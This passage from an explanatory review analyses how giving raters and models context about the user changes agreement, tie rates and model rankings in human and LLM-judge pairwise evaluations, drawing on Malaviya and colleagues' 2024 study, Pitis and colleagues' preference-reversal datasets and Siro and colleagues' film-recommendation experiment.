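Six graduate students also judged a small sample of the answers. They agreed 94% of the time on the standard prompts, far more often than the people in the 2024 study. But Itzhak and colleagues had chosen comparisons that were easier to judge and on which at least two LLM judges already agreed. The students agreed less often on the few rewritten prompts in the sample, where the answers were longer, and the researchers consider that result inconclusive.

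## How context changes win rates and model rankings

Context that makes raters agree more often may also change which model they prefer. To test this, Malaviya and colleagues took the most common verdict on each item and reported how often it favoured each model or was a tie. Each cell below gives the first model's win rate, the second model's win rate and the tie rate, in percent.

| Raters and models compared | No context | Context to raters only | Context to models and raters |
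|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Three people** | | | |
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash / tie | 40.2 / 48.8 / 11.0 | 40.9 / 50.5 / 8.6 | 52.8 / 33.0 / 14.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B / tie | 58.8 / 37.5 / 3.8 | 45.9 / 36.5 / 17.7 | 55.6 / 24.4 / 20.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large / tie | 38.8 / 54.1 / 7.1 | 36.7 / 50.0 / 13.3 | 49.4 / 34.5 / 16.1 |
| **Five LLM judges** | | | |
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash / tie | 39.1 / 53.0 / 7.9 | 53.7 / 46.0 / 0.3 | 68.1 / 31.8 / 0.2 |
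| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B / tie | 47.4 / 47.1 / 5.6 | 44.9 / 54.6 / 0.6 | 75.3 / 24.5 / 0.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large / tie | 55.2 / 39.2 / 5.7 | 46.7 / 52.9 / 0.4 | 63.9 / 35.9 / 0.2 |

In the main example, GPT-4o trailed Gemini when neither the models nor the raters had context, but led it comfortably when both did. Human raters and LLM judges both reversed their preference on this pair. Human raters also switched from preferring Jamba to preferring Gemma. LLM judges preferred Gemma in the first and last columns of the table but Jamba in the middle one, so comparing only the first and last columns would miss two reversals.

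### Separating the raters' change from the models' change

The middle column makes it possible to separate the effect of informing the raters from the effect of the models' new answers.

Let L be the first model's win rate minus the second's. The total change in this lead is then

L(both) − L(none) = [L(raters only) − L(none)] + [L(both) − L(raters only)].

The first bracket is the effect of showing raters the context without changing how the answers are written. The second is the effect of regenerating the answers with context when raters see the context in both cases. Both effects are in percentage points, and a negative lead means the second model is ahead.

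| Raters and lead measured | Lead with no context | Effect of showing context to raters | Effect of regenerating answers | Lead with context to both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Three people** | | | | |
| GPT-4o over Gemini | −8.5 | −1.1 | +29.5 | +19.8 |
| Claude over Llama | +21.3 | −11.8 | +21.7 | +31.1 |
| Gemma over Jamba | −15.3 | +2.0 | +28.3 | +14.9 |
| **Five LLM judges** | | | | |
| GPT-4o over Gemini | −13.9 | +21.6 | +28.6 | +36.3 |
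| Claude over Llama | +0.3 | −10.0 | +60.5 | +50.8 |
| Gemma over Jamba | +16.0 | −22.3 | +34.2 | +28.0 |

People barely changed their verdicts on GPT-4o and Gemini when they learned about the user. GPT-4o won 40% of items and Gemini won 49% before, compared with 41% and 51% after. The order reversed only when the models wrote new answers, with GPT-4o winning 53% to 33%.

LLM judges preferred Gemini by 53% to 39% without context, but GPT-4o by 54% to 46% when only the judges saw the context. When the models also received the context and wrote new answers, GPT-4o's lead grew to 68% against 32%. Over 40% of the total change in margin towards GPT-4o therefore came before either model had received any context.

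GPT-4o had a large final lead over Gemini even though it followed the context only slightly better. By the study's count, GPT-4o's answers with context satisfied an average of 7.7 of the roughly nine follow-up question-answer pairs, and Gemini's satisfied 7.4. Without context, the averages were 5.3 and 5.1. Pairwise judgments can turn a small difference into a large lead because a slightly better answer earns the same win as a much better one.

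Regenerating the answers helped the first-named model in all three pairs, with both kinds of rater. Showing context to LLM judges helped the first-named model in one pair (GPT-4o) and the second-named model in the other two (Llama and Jamba).

The size of each effect depends partly on whether the raters or the models get context first. The study didn't test a fourth setting, in which only the models see context, so it can't show how answers written with context would have affected the verdicts of raters who knew nothing about the user. Those answers might have made little difference, or even counted against the model that tailored its answer more closely.

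The study also didn't have the models write a second set of answers without context. Language models usually produce a different answer each time, so some verdicts would probably have changed anyway. Such changes should mostly cancel out over 1,881 queries, but they add noise to a human sample of 100. Raters who received context also received different instructions, which complicates estimates of the effect of showing context.

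### How firm the human results are

Malaviya and colleagues don't report significance tests for the win rates. The human win rates can be tested by converting the percentages back into item counts, as in the agreement calculations.

The table gives all the recovered counts. The p-values were calculated from those counts and do not come from the paper. Each is the chance of a lead at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if a coin toss had decided every non-tied item.

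| Models compared by people | No context | Context to raters only | Context to models and raters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 33–40, 9 ties (p = 0.48) | 38–47, 8 ties (p = 0.39) | 48–30, 13 ties (p = 0.05) |
| Claude and Llama | 47–30, 3 ties (p = 0.07) | 39–31, 15 ties (p = 0.40) | 50–22, 18 ties (p = 0.001) |
| Gemma and Jamba | 33–46, 6 ties (p = 0.18) | 33–45, 12 ties (p = 0.21) | 43–30, 14 ties (p = 0.16) |

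Among the nine human rankings, only Claude's lead over Llama when models and raters both had context is clear. GPT-4o's lead over Gemini in the same setting is borderline. Every human ranking without context could easily be due to chance, except perhaps Claude's lead. People had no clear preference between GPT-4o and Gemini without context and leaned towards GPT-4o with it, so the results don't establish that context reversed a preference for Gemini.

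Excluding ties, GPT-4o won 45% of items both without context and when only the raters saw it, then 62% after the models regenerated their answers (p ≈ 0.03 for the rise). Gemma's win rate stayed at 42% when raters saw context and rose to 59% with new answers (p = 0.04). Claude's win rate went from 61% to 56% and then to 69%, but neither change was significant (p = 0.51 and p = 0.09).

There is fairly good evidence that regenerating the models' answers changed people's verdicts. All three pairs moved in the same direction, and the first-named model gained about 16 points on average, with a margin of error of 9. The two p-values just under 0.05, out of six tests, are weak evidence on their own. These tests treat the items in each setting as separate samples. If the researchers used the same queries throughout, a test that paired them could be more precise, but it would need the individual verdicts.

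The finding that context barely changed people's preferences is very uncertain. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the estimated change is about half a point, with a margin of error of about 16 points. The LLM judges shifted by 11 points on this pair, and people may have shifted just as much without it showing up in the sample.

The LLM judges' results are much less likely to be due to chance. Their percentages for GPT-4o and Gemini match counts out of all 1,881 queries, with 735 wins to 997 without context, 1,010 to 866 when only the judges saw context, and 1,280 to 598 when both the judges and the models did. Even the closest of these results has a p-value of about 0.001. Eight of the nine LLM rankings are significant at the 5% level, the exception being Claude and Llama without context, where Claude leads by about five queries.

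The paper says it excluded items without a clear majority, but these counts account for every item. Five judges can split two, two and one, and some panels almost certainly did when ties were common. The researchers must have assigned a winner to those items, but the paper doesn't explain how. This should matter little for the results with context, because ties were so rare there.

The p-values for LLM judges also apply only to the five models on each panel. They indicate that the same panel would probably choose the same winner on a new sample of similar queries, but a different panel might not.

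### When people and LLM judges choose different winners

| Models compared | No context | Context to raters only | Context to models and raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | Gemini for both groups | **People: Gemini. LLM judges: GPT-4o** | GPT-4o for both groups |
| Claude and Llama | Claude for both groups | **People: Claude. LLM judges: Llama** | Claude for both groups |
| Gemma and Jamba | **People: Jamba. LLM judges: Gemma** | Jamba for both groups | Gemma for both groups |

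When only the raters had context, people and LLM judges chose different winners in two of the three pairs, even though agreement within each group had risen in all three. Higher agreement among LLM judges therefore doesn't show that they agree more with people. Five judges may interpret the same nine preferences alike but weigh them differently from a human rater. When the models also had context, the two groups chose the same winner in every pair.

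Counting winners exaggerates how far apart the groups were, though, because a small difference near 50% can change the winner. When only the raters had context, GPT-4o won 54% of non-tied items with LLM judges and 45% with people, while Claude won 45% with LLM judges and 56% with people. These differences could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.10 and 0.08).

LLM judges and people disagreed most clearly when neither the models nor the raters had context. Gemma beat Jamba on 58% of untied items with LLM judges but only 42% with people (p = 0.003). When the raters saw context, the LLM judges switched to preferring Jamba, as people already did. Averaged over the three model pairs, the gap between LLM judges and people was about 10 points with no context, 8 when only the raters had it and 6 when the models had it too. Sampling error in the human results alone would produce an average gap of about 4 or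 5 points, so the two groups may have agreed quite closely when both models and raters had context.

Comparing both groups on the same items would be more precise, but the study doesn't report how the LLM judges voted on the samples that people rated.

### Why ties became more common for people and rare for LLM judges

Without context, a tie was the winning verdict on 4% to 11% of items judged by humans and 6% to 8% of items judged by LLMs. With context, ties became more common in five of the six human comparisons and fell below 1% in every LLM comparison. In the remaining human comparison, between GPT-4o and Gemini with context given only to raters, ties fell from nine to eight.

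The share of ties also rises when all 300 human items are counted, including those without a majority. The majority chose a tie on 6% of items without context, 12% with context given only to raters, and 15% with context given to both. Leaving out the items without a majority could distort the rates above, since there were more of them in the setting without context.

Much of this may be because people saw on their screens how many follow-up pairs each answer satisfied, and two equal totals are an obvious reason to call a tie. LLM judges didn't see these totals. They could still call a tie, but they also had a list of about nine preferences on which the answers might differ, and a judge that looks for any difference will usually find one in a list that long.

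LLM judges also seldom call ties in other comparisons. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 judge about 5,100 comparisons between models with access to web search. The people who asked the questions called 20.5% of the comparisons ties and said both answers were bad in another 11.4%. GPT-4.1 put only 4.25% in either group. Its prompt may have contributed, because it specifically recommended a tie only for answers with the same sources and nearly identical information.

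The low tie rates are partly due to asking judges to compare two answers directly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), direct comparison produced ties on 3.9% of pairs. When the judge scored each answer separately, 59.8% of the same pairs received equal scores.

A judge's instructions can also change how often it calls a tie. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) gave three newer judges 50 pairs of answers to financial questions. Both answers in each pair were correct, but one left out a step in the reasoning. With no instructions to ignore citations, or only mild ones, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash chose the more complete answer 88% to 98% of the time. With the strictest instructions, they called a tie on 91% to 100% of the same comparisons. The judges in the 2024 study called almost no ties, but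 they could have called many more if the prompt had been worded differently.

Changes in ties can also make a model's win rate misleading. When human raters saw context, Claude's win rate fell by 13 points. Most of that drop went to ties, which rose from 3% to 15%, while Llama's win rate rose only from 30% to 31%. If raters call a tie because both answers fit the user equally well, Claude may have lost an advantage without becoming the worse choice.

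Rating systems usually treat a tie as evidence that two models are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) question this in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, using three sets of real votes, 30% to 40% of which were ties. Ratings that ignored ties were slightly better at predicting later results, including ties. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but the gap between the two models' ratings made little difference. If context makes a vague question more objective, people may call more ties even though the models are no closer in overall quality.

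### What a reversal between neighbours means for a leaderboard

In their summary for the Allen Institute for AI, Malaviya and colleagues suggest that current leaderboards may not reflect how well models handle more specific or personalised requests. The results support this for closely matched models, but a reversal between third and fourth place is little evidence that either model would change places with the one in twentieth.

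Models next to each other in a ranking can swap places even without any change in context. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the most influential votes on several leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena data, removing two of 57,477 votes swapped first and second place. In both votes, one version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked below 40th. This is a worst case, because the researchers chose the most damaging votes, but they also found that rankings were easier to reverse when scores were closer. MT-Bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert raters, was more robust, and changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 human verdicts.

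The size of a shift is more informative than the reversal itself. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) rates models on the Elo scale, a rescaling of Bradley-Terry scores. A model that leads by Δ points has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)),

where a win counts as one and a tie as half. Applied in reverse to the human verdicts, this formula puts GPT-4o about 30 points behind Gemini with no context and 70 points ahead with context to both. The total swing is about 100 points, with a margin of error almost as large. For LLM judges, GPT-4o goes from 49 points behind to 132 ahead.

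A swing of 100 points could move a model past several competitors on a crowded leaderboard. But comparing two models shows only how they changed relative to each other. GPT-4o may have gained 100 points on every other model, Gemini may have lost 100 to every other model, or both may have changed. Each possibility would produce a different leaderboard, and telling them apart would require comparisons with many other models under the same conditions.

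The effect would also be smaller on a full benchmark, because the experiment used only the 53% of sampled queries that three models flagged as needing context. If GPT-4o's score from human raters rose to 60% on these queries and stayed at its no-context level of about 46% on the rest, its overall score would be about 53%. It would still overtake Gemini, but by only about 20 Elo points.

When both models and raters had context, people and LLM judges each ranked the models in all three pairs in the same order as Chatbot Arena. Without context, people matched the Arena order in one pair and LLM judges in two. The full match with context may be because the higher-ranked models make better use of extra information, but three matches would happen by chance one time in eight. The setting where only raters had context is arguably the closest of the three to the Arena, where visitors know what they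 want but may not have told the models. In that setting, people and LLM judges each matched the Arena order in only one pair, a different one for each group.

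## Whether the context or the instructions changed the verdicts

In the 2024 study, raters who saw context were also told to favour the answer that met more of the user's preferences. Malaviya and colleagues always made these two changes together, so their results can't separate the effect of the context from the effect of the instruction.

The new task could raise agreement even if the context were worthless. Suppose the pumpkin pie raters received a list of randomly chosen preferences, and one recipe met six of them while the other met five. Every rater who counted correctly would choose the first recipe, whatever they thought of either pie.

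The instructions could also change the winner. The LLM judges' prompt with context asked for the "most relevant and complete answer", and that wording alone might favor a model that writes fuller answers. When only the LLM judges saw context, GPT-4o overtook Gemini, but either the context or the new prompt could have caused this.

### The case for explicit criteria and the missing controls

Malaviya and colleagues think context helps by giving raters explicit criteria. They suggest that LLM judges responded to context more strongly than people did because the judges systematically checked whether each answer met the stated constraints. They also cite earlier work that reduced judges' biases by giving them clearer criteria. On this view, the checklist is part of the experimental treatment, because a rater who learns that the user has hypertension gains nothing without checking the answers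 for advice about it.

This is a good defence of the method as a whole, because a developer who wants more consistent verdicts may not care whether the facts or the checklist produced them. But the study also claims that raters make arbitrary judgments because they don't know who is asking. If a pointless checklist raised agreement just as much, that explanation would lose most of its support.

Two more conditions would have helped to settle the question:

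| Instructions to raters | No context | Irrelevant context | The user's context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | tested | not tested | **not tested** |
| Check each preference, then favour the higher count | impossible | **not tested** | tested |

Using the checklist with irrelevant context would measure how much agreement comes from raters counting the same items. The items would work best if they were easy to check but useless to the baker, such as whether a recipe has an even number of steps. Preferences about a Swiss holiday would work less well because they would apply to neither pie recipe, so most raters would call a tie.

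Using the real context with the old instruction would show whether raters use facts about the user without being told how. Even then, LLM judges might decide by counting how many facts favor each answer. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gave judges five yes-or-no criteria and told them not to pick a winner when the criteria conflicted. Judges without a reasoning mode often picked one anyway. Of these unsupported choices, 577 stayed the same when the answers swapped places, and all 577 followed the majority of the criteria, which the instructions had ruled out.

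The closest evidence on checklists alone comes from Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* They had GPT-4o write checklists for existing tasks, without adding facts about a user, and tested eight LLM judges on 885 pairs of answers with human labels. Six of the eight were least accurate without a checklist, even though they wrote out their reasoning before deciding. The best kind of checklist varied between judges, and the benefits were less consistent when judges scored answers one at a time. The experiment shows that a checklist can improve pairwise verdicts without new information about the asker, but because it measured accuracy against human labels, it can't show how much the 2024 checklist raised agreement between judges.

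Irrelevant information can also have effects that look like those of useful context. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge used a source document to look for errors in answers. As a control, the researchers replaced the source with a document of the same length from another item. The judge flagged more text, and some of the extra flags matched real errors by chance. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) attached irrelevant labels to pairs of answers from the same model. The labels shifted the verdicts of several small judges, but a different prompting method almost eliminated the effect.

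### Reversing a preference by changing only the context

A cleaner test keeps the instructions fixed and changes the facts. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built two datasets for this purpose in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. They reasoned that a judge can go wrong by assuming the wrong context, or by misjudging the answers even with the right context.

Let Δ_c be the true difference in value between two answers in context *c*, and let Δ̂_c be the judge's estimate of it. If the judge assumes context *ĉ* when the real one is *c*, its error has an upper limit:

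|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|.

The term |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| is the error the judge would make if it knew the context. The term |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ| is how much its estimate changes because it assumed the wrong context. Stating the context removes the second term, so how much this helps depends on how well judges use the context they are given.

The datasets measure this with "reasonable preference reversals". Each item has one prompt, two answers and two contexts, and switching the context reverses which answer is better. In one item, the prompt is a request for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first answer is about vitamin C, manganese and the topping's origins in 1960s Canada, and the second is about sales, customer choice and supply chains.

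In one dataset, the context is a criterion, a short statement of what the answer should contain. For the pizza essay, the criterion is either verified nutritional and historical facts or the economic impact on the food industry. In the other dataset, the context is a scenario that explains why somebody is asking. One student needs the essay for a nutrition class, and another is preparing for a business studies competition.

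A judge that ignores the context gives the same verdict for both students, so it is right about one and wrong about the other. Its expected accuracy is 50%, even if it strongly prefers longer answers or a certain style, and it can only do better by using the context.

| Judge | No context | Stated criterion | Described scenario |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion parameters | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
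| Llama 3 Instruct, 8 billion parameters | 49.4% | 85.0% | 74.5% |
| Mistral reward model | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same reward model after training on reversals | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| People (100 samples) | not tested | 97.0% | 95.0% |

These results are strong evidence that LLM judges can use context, because a general instruction to count or be thorough could not make a judge prefer the nutrition essay for one student and the business essay for the other.

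But the judges used scenarios much less reliably than criteria. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell 15 points when it had to work out what a student needed, while people's fell only two. If a judge is 75% accurate in both contexts, it gets both users' verdicts right on only 50% to 75% of pairs and gets at least one wrong on the rest.

This difference matters for the 2024 study because its follow-up question-answer pairs mixed explicit requests with facts about the user, and the LLM judges may have relied more on the requests. The two tests are only loosely comparable, though, because GPT-4 Turbo scored each answer separately in the reversal test, while the 2024 judges compared two answers directly.

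High accuracy with context is weak evidence that a judge uses the context unless its accuracy without context is low. On Preference Bench, an older dataset that also supplies a context for each comparison, GPT-4 Turbo scored 85.4% without the context and 86.0% with it. One answer was usually better regardless of the context, so the judge hardly needed it.

### Telling judges to prefer bad answers

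Pitis and colleagues also tested whether judges would abandon their usual preferences when told to. They added one of two unusual criteria to comparisons from Chatbot Arena and Preference Bench. In the "negative" criterion, they requested examples of bad responses and told the judge to rate poor answers higher. In the "nonsense" criterion, they requested nonsensical responses and random ratings.

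A judge that followed the negative criterion perfectly would reverse its normal verdicts. GPT-4 Turbo normally agreed with 72% of the Arena votes in the sample, so a full reversal would have lowered its agreement to 28%, but it fell only to 39%. On Preference Bench, a full reversal would have given about 15% agreement, and the actual agreement was 31%.

Telling some smaller models to reward bad answers barely changed their verdicts. Agreement with Arena votes fell from 73% to 70% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 Instruct, and from 77% to 72% for UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model. Under the nonsense criterion, random ratings should have produced 50% agreement. GPT-4 Turbo came very close to 50% on both datasets, but UltraRM still agreed with 72% of Arena votes.

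The reward models' failures are not very surprising, because developers train such models to give good answers high scores, and many were rarely or never trained on requests to do the opposite. Both criteria are closer to instructions than to facts about a user. The results complicate the confound in the 2024 study, because a judge may fail to respond to a new instruction as well as to a new context. Researchers have to measure the size of each effect for each judge.

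### Why the reversal scores are flattering

Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned the Mistral reward model on about 34,000 examples from their own training data and an existing preference dataset. On new prompts in the reversal data, its accuracy rose from 86.7% to 98.5% with criteria and from 74.9% to 96.2% with scenarios, slightly above the human results.

These scores come from unusually clear cases. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the data through a series of prompts designed to produce comparisons people would agree on, and the researchers acknowledge that this made the task "easy". The pizza example has one decisive difference, and the business scenario states that the student wants to highlight economic benefits. Real users may want several things that conflict, and neither answer may provide them. In the 2024 study, three people who saw the same context were unanimous on only about a third of items.

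The trained model had a further advantage because its test questions came from the same process as its training data. On Multifaceted Bench, a dataset from another research group, its accuracy was 78.7%, compared with 67.9% before training and 64.0% for GPT-4 Turbo. The training therefore taught it something general about using context, but much less than the scores of 96% and 98% suggest.

### Tests with real answers and newer judges

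Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, ran a similar test on pairs of answers from real Arena conversations. GPT-4o read each pair and wrote criteria favouring each answer. When the criteria supported the answer that the Arena voter had chosen, GPT-4.1 picked it 95.7% of the time. When they supported the other answer, its accuracy fell to 89.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell further, from 95.1% to 83.3%.

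The researchers attribute this gap to preferences that the judges learned in training. A model with 4 billion parameters, which they trained on similar data, scored about 97% in both cases, so the criteria evidently contained enough information. The gap is therefore probably not due to GPT-4o having more difficulty writing convincing criteria for the less popular answer.

Like the synthetic test, this one favoured the judges, because GPT-4o had seen both answers when it wrote the criteria. When the researchers added criteria that had no bearing on the choice, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the less popular answers fell from 89.3% to 82.2%. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a judge's verdict on one criterion changes with the other criteria it checks at the same time.

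The closest match to the missing controls comes from safety evaluation. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on whether user requests were safe, and varied the context and the instructions separately.

The test of context used 194 requests containing slang or references that appeared after July 2024. The judges saw each request with no explanation of the new term, with the correct explanation, or with an explanation from a different request. Correct explanations raised the average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, by 0.06. Irrelevant explanations had little effect on overall performance, so the gain came from the content of the correct explanations, not just the extra text. On another set of requests in four languages, explaining local terms did not consistently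 help, probably because most of the judges already knew them.

To test the effect of instructions, the researchers kept the requests the same and changed the definition of "unsafe". In the multilingual set, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5% on average. They changed more than twice as many when the prompt called the categories "1" and "2" and didn't mention safety. The judges could evidently apply much of the new definition, but their existing concept of safety interfered.

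Judges that responded more to context did not reliably respond more to instructions. Similar tests on preference judgments could produce different results, since developers train models heavily on what counts as unsafe but probably not on what counts as a good pie recipe for a beginner. Still, the experiment shows that researchers can measure the two effects separately.

A smaller judge did much worse when its instructions changed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reversed the meaning of a scoring criterion while keeping the medical conversation and answer the same. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. In most of the remaining cases, it marked the answer as failing both the original criterion and its opposite.

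Some of those double failures may be correct. For example, an answer that never mentions a dose fails both a criterion asking for the right dose and one asking for the wrong dose. But the judge also did poorly when the researchers kept the criterion fixed and compared an answer written to satisfy it with one written to violate it. It told the two answers apart correctly in 37.7% of 493 pairs and reversed them in 17.8%.

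### How often verdicts change without new information

Some verdicts would change even if both the context and the instructions stayed the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict on that pair. About half of the pairs were fairly stable, averaging 2.9%, while the others averaged 23.6%.

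Two runs can disagree more often than these figures suggest. If a judge picks the same answer 80% of the time, 20% of its verdicts differ from the majority, but two separate runs will disagree 32% of the time.

Rewording the prompt also changed some results. Yagubyan wrote a second prompt with the same meaning and tried it on ten of the pairs. The most common verdict changed in five of 20 cases, counting each judge separately. Some of these changes may have been due to chance, because each result came from 20 runs and some pairs were close to an even split. The new prompt also included step-by-step instructions, so it changed more than the phrasing.

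These rates are only a rough guide, because the study used just two small models from one company and deliberately chose answers of similar quality, which makes verdicts less stable. It also randomised the order of the answers in each run, so some of the variation came from the judges' bias towards whichever answer appeared first. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model's output less random, cut the average rate of departures to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

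Renumbering the levels of a scoring scale can change judges' scores even when the levels' descriptions stay the same. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), many judges' scores shifted more after renumbering than when the scoring was repeated unchanged.

A change of prompt is a bigger problem for the LLM judges' win rates in the 2024 study than random changes are, because it can push many verdicts in the same direction. Malaviya and colleagues changed their prompt far more than Yagubyan did.

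Random changes matter more for agreement. Suppose five judges choose between two possible verdicts and share the same underlying preference on every pair, but each departs from it at random 13.6% of the time. Their agreement rate would average 87%. If a clear counting rule halved the departures, the rate would rise to 93%. This six-point gain would be about as large as some in the 2024 study, even though the judges' underlying preferences had not changed.

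## When more context lowers agreement

In the 2024 query study, raters saw either no context or a list of roughly nine facts about the user. That comparison can't show whether three facts would have worked better than nine, or whether extra facts eventually do harm. An experiment on film recommendations published the same year varied the amount of context and found that adding more can lower agreement as well as raise it.

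### Showing raters more of a conversation

*Context Does Matter* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024) used 40 conversations from ReDial, a dataset in which one person looks for a film and another acts as a recommendation system. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated one of the system's replies from each conversation. They saw the current exchange alone, with three earlier messages, or with seven, which the researchers treated as the full conversation. Three people rated each reply in each condition.

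The researchers collected separate ratings of relevance and usefulness. For relevance, raters decided whether a recommended film met the user's stated preferences. For usefulness, they also saw the user's next message and rated the reply very, somewhat or not useful. The researchers included that message because a film can match a request and still be useless to someone who dislikes its main actor.

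Raters agreed more on relevance when they saw more of the conversation. Cohen's kappa was 0.53 with no earlier messages, 0.61 with three and 0.70 with seven. For usefulness, kappa rose from 0.64 to 0.68 with three earlier messages, then fell to 0.56 with seven. A rank correlation between the raters' usefulness scores also rose and then fell, from 0.54 to 0.60 to 0.41.

Siro and colleagues attribute the fall in agreement to conflicts between the earlier conversation and the user's next message. For example, a user might say early on that they have seen *Titanic*, then reply that they will watch it tonight when the system recommends it anyway. Raters who see only the end of the conversation have an easy decision because the user sounds pleased, but those who see all of it have to decide whether recommending a film the user has already seen can be useful, and careful raters may disagree about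 that.

The explanation is plausible, and it fits the fairly high agreement on usefulness when raters saw no earlier messages, since they could already learn a lot from the user's reaction. But the researchers didn't report how many conversations contained such a conflict. They also didn't hide the next message from some usefulness raters, which would have tested the explanation directly. The usefulness and relevance tasks also used different criteria and rating scales, so the next message may not be the only reason their results differed.

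The fall could also be due to chance. All the kappas were significantly above zero, but the paper doesn't test the differences between them. A rough calculation that treats the labels as equally common and each condition as a separate sample of 40 gives a margin of error for the difference between two kappas of about 0.26 for relevance and 0.21 for usefulness. The rise of 0.17 in relevance and the fall of 0.12 in usefulness are both within those margins. The comparison was probably somewhat more precise than this, because every condition used the same replies.

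### Why raters without context are more lenient

Context changed both the ratings and the agreement between raters. Raters who saw no earlier messages called more replies relevant and more replies useful. Siro and colleagues attribute this to a lack of evidence against the reply. If a user asks for something similar to an earlier request, a rater who can't see that request has little reason to object to the system's suggestion.

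For usefulness, labels from raters who saw no earlier messages matched labels from raters who saw the full conversation on only 14.6% of replies. Random choice among three equally common labels would match about a third of the time, so the earlier messages probably pushed many ratings in the same direction. For relevance, the labels matched 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice between two equally common labels. Raters within each group agreed moderately well or better, yet the groups often labeled the same reply differently. High agreement among raters who are all missing the same information is therefore weak evidence that they would give the same labels if they had it.

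A newer experiment found that an LLM judge was similarly lenient, but only for some users. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3 rate the safety of health and financial advice on a seven-point scale. Without a description of the user, the judge rated the advice at about 5. For highly vulnerable users, such as those with heavy debts and a chronic illness, it rated the same advice at about 3. For users with few vulnerabilities, it rated the advice at 5 to 6, so the judge without context was, if anything, slightly too strict for them. The researchers did not check the judge's scores against human experts' scores.

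Pairwise judgments would mostly hide this kind of leniency, because a rater who judges both answers too generously still has to pick one or call a tie. The 2024 query study therefore can't show whether its raters without context were too generous to both models.

### The user's own words and a model's paraphrase

Reading a whole conversation is slow, so Siro and colleagues also tested three shorter substitutes. Raters saw the current exchange with one of these additions:

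- **The user's first request.** A simple program searched for phrases such as "looking for" and "recommend me", then copied the first message in which the user asked for a film or stated a preference.
- **A statement of the user's need.** GPT-4 read the conversation up to that point and wrote a concise goal beginning "the user wants".
- **A summary.** GPT-4 condensed the conversation to about half its length. The researchers discarded any summary that left out more than a third of the films mentioned, and had GPT-4 write a new one.

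The table compares the resulting kappas with those from the first part of the experiment.

| What raters saw besides the current exchange | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three earlier messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven earlier messages | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4's summary | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's statement of the user's need | 0.51 | 0.53 |

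Raters agreed most on both relevance and usefulness when given the user's first request as context, even more than when given the full conversation. They agreed least when given GPT-4's statement of the same user's need. Compared with no context, that statement lowered agreement slightly for relevance and by 0.11 for usefulness.

These numbers don't support the paper's more general claims about generated context. Siro and colleagues write that automatically generated context improves agreement when raters have no earlier messages, and conclude that evaluators can rely on automatic methods, including language models, to make raters more productive. But only one of the four kappas for GPT-4's text, the summary's 0.60 for relevance, was higher than the kappa with no context. The clear gains came from the program that copied the user's words without generating any new text. GPT-4's summaries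 may still have had the more modest benefit of saving raters some reading without much loss of agreement.

The difference between the user's words and GPT-4's statement is one of the firmer results, although the sample is small. It averages 0.21 over both criteria, with a margin of error of about 0.17 on the same rough assumptions as before. The evidence that GPT-4's statement was worse than no context is much weaker, because that difference averages only about 0.07.

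The researchers suggest that language models sometimes fail to represent the order of a conversation and the way the user writes. Raters also complained that the summaries didn't convey the user's emotions. A rater learns more from reading that a user is "desperate for something funny" than from reading "the user wants a comedy". Newer models may paraphrase better than GPT-4.

Copying the first request also suited this dataset, because ReDial users tend to keep one preference throughout a conversation. If a user asked for a comedy and then changed their mind, the copied message would mislead every rater in the same way, so agreement could stay high while the ratings got worse. Siro and colleagues acknowledge that the labels with the copied request may not always have been the most accurate. They recommend language models for conversations in which preferences shift, but didn't test that recommendation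 in their experiment.

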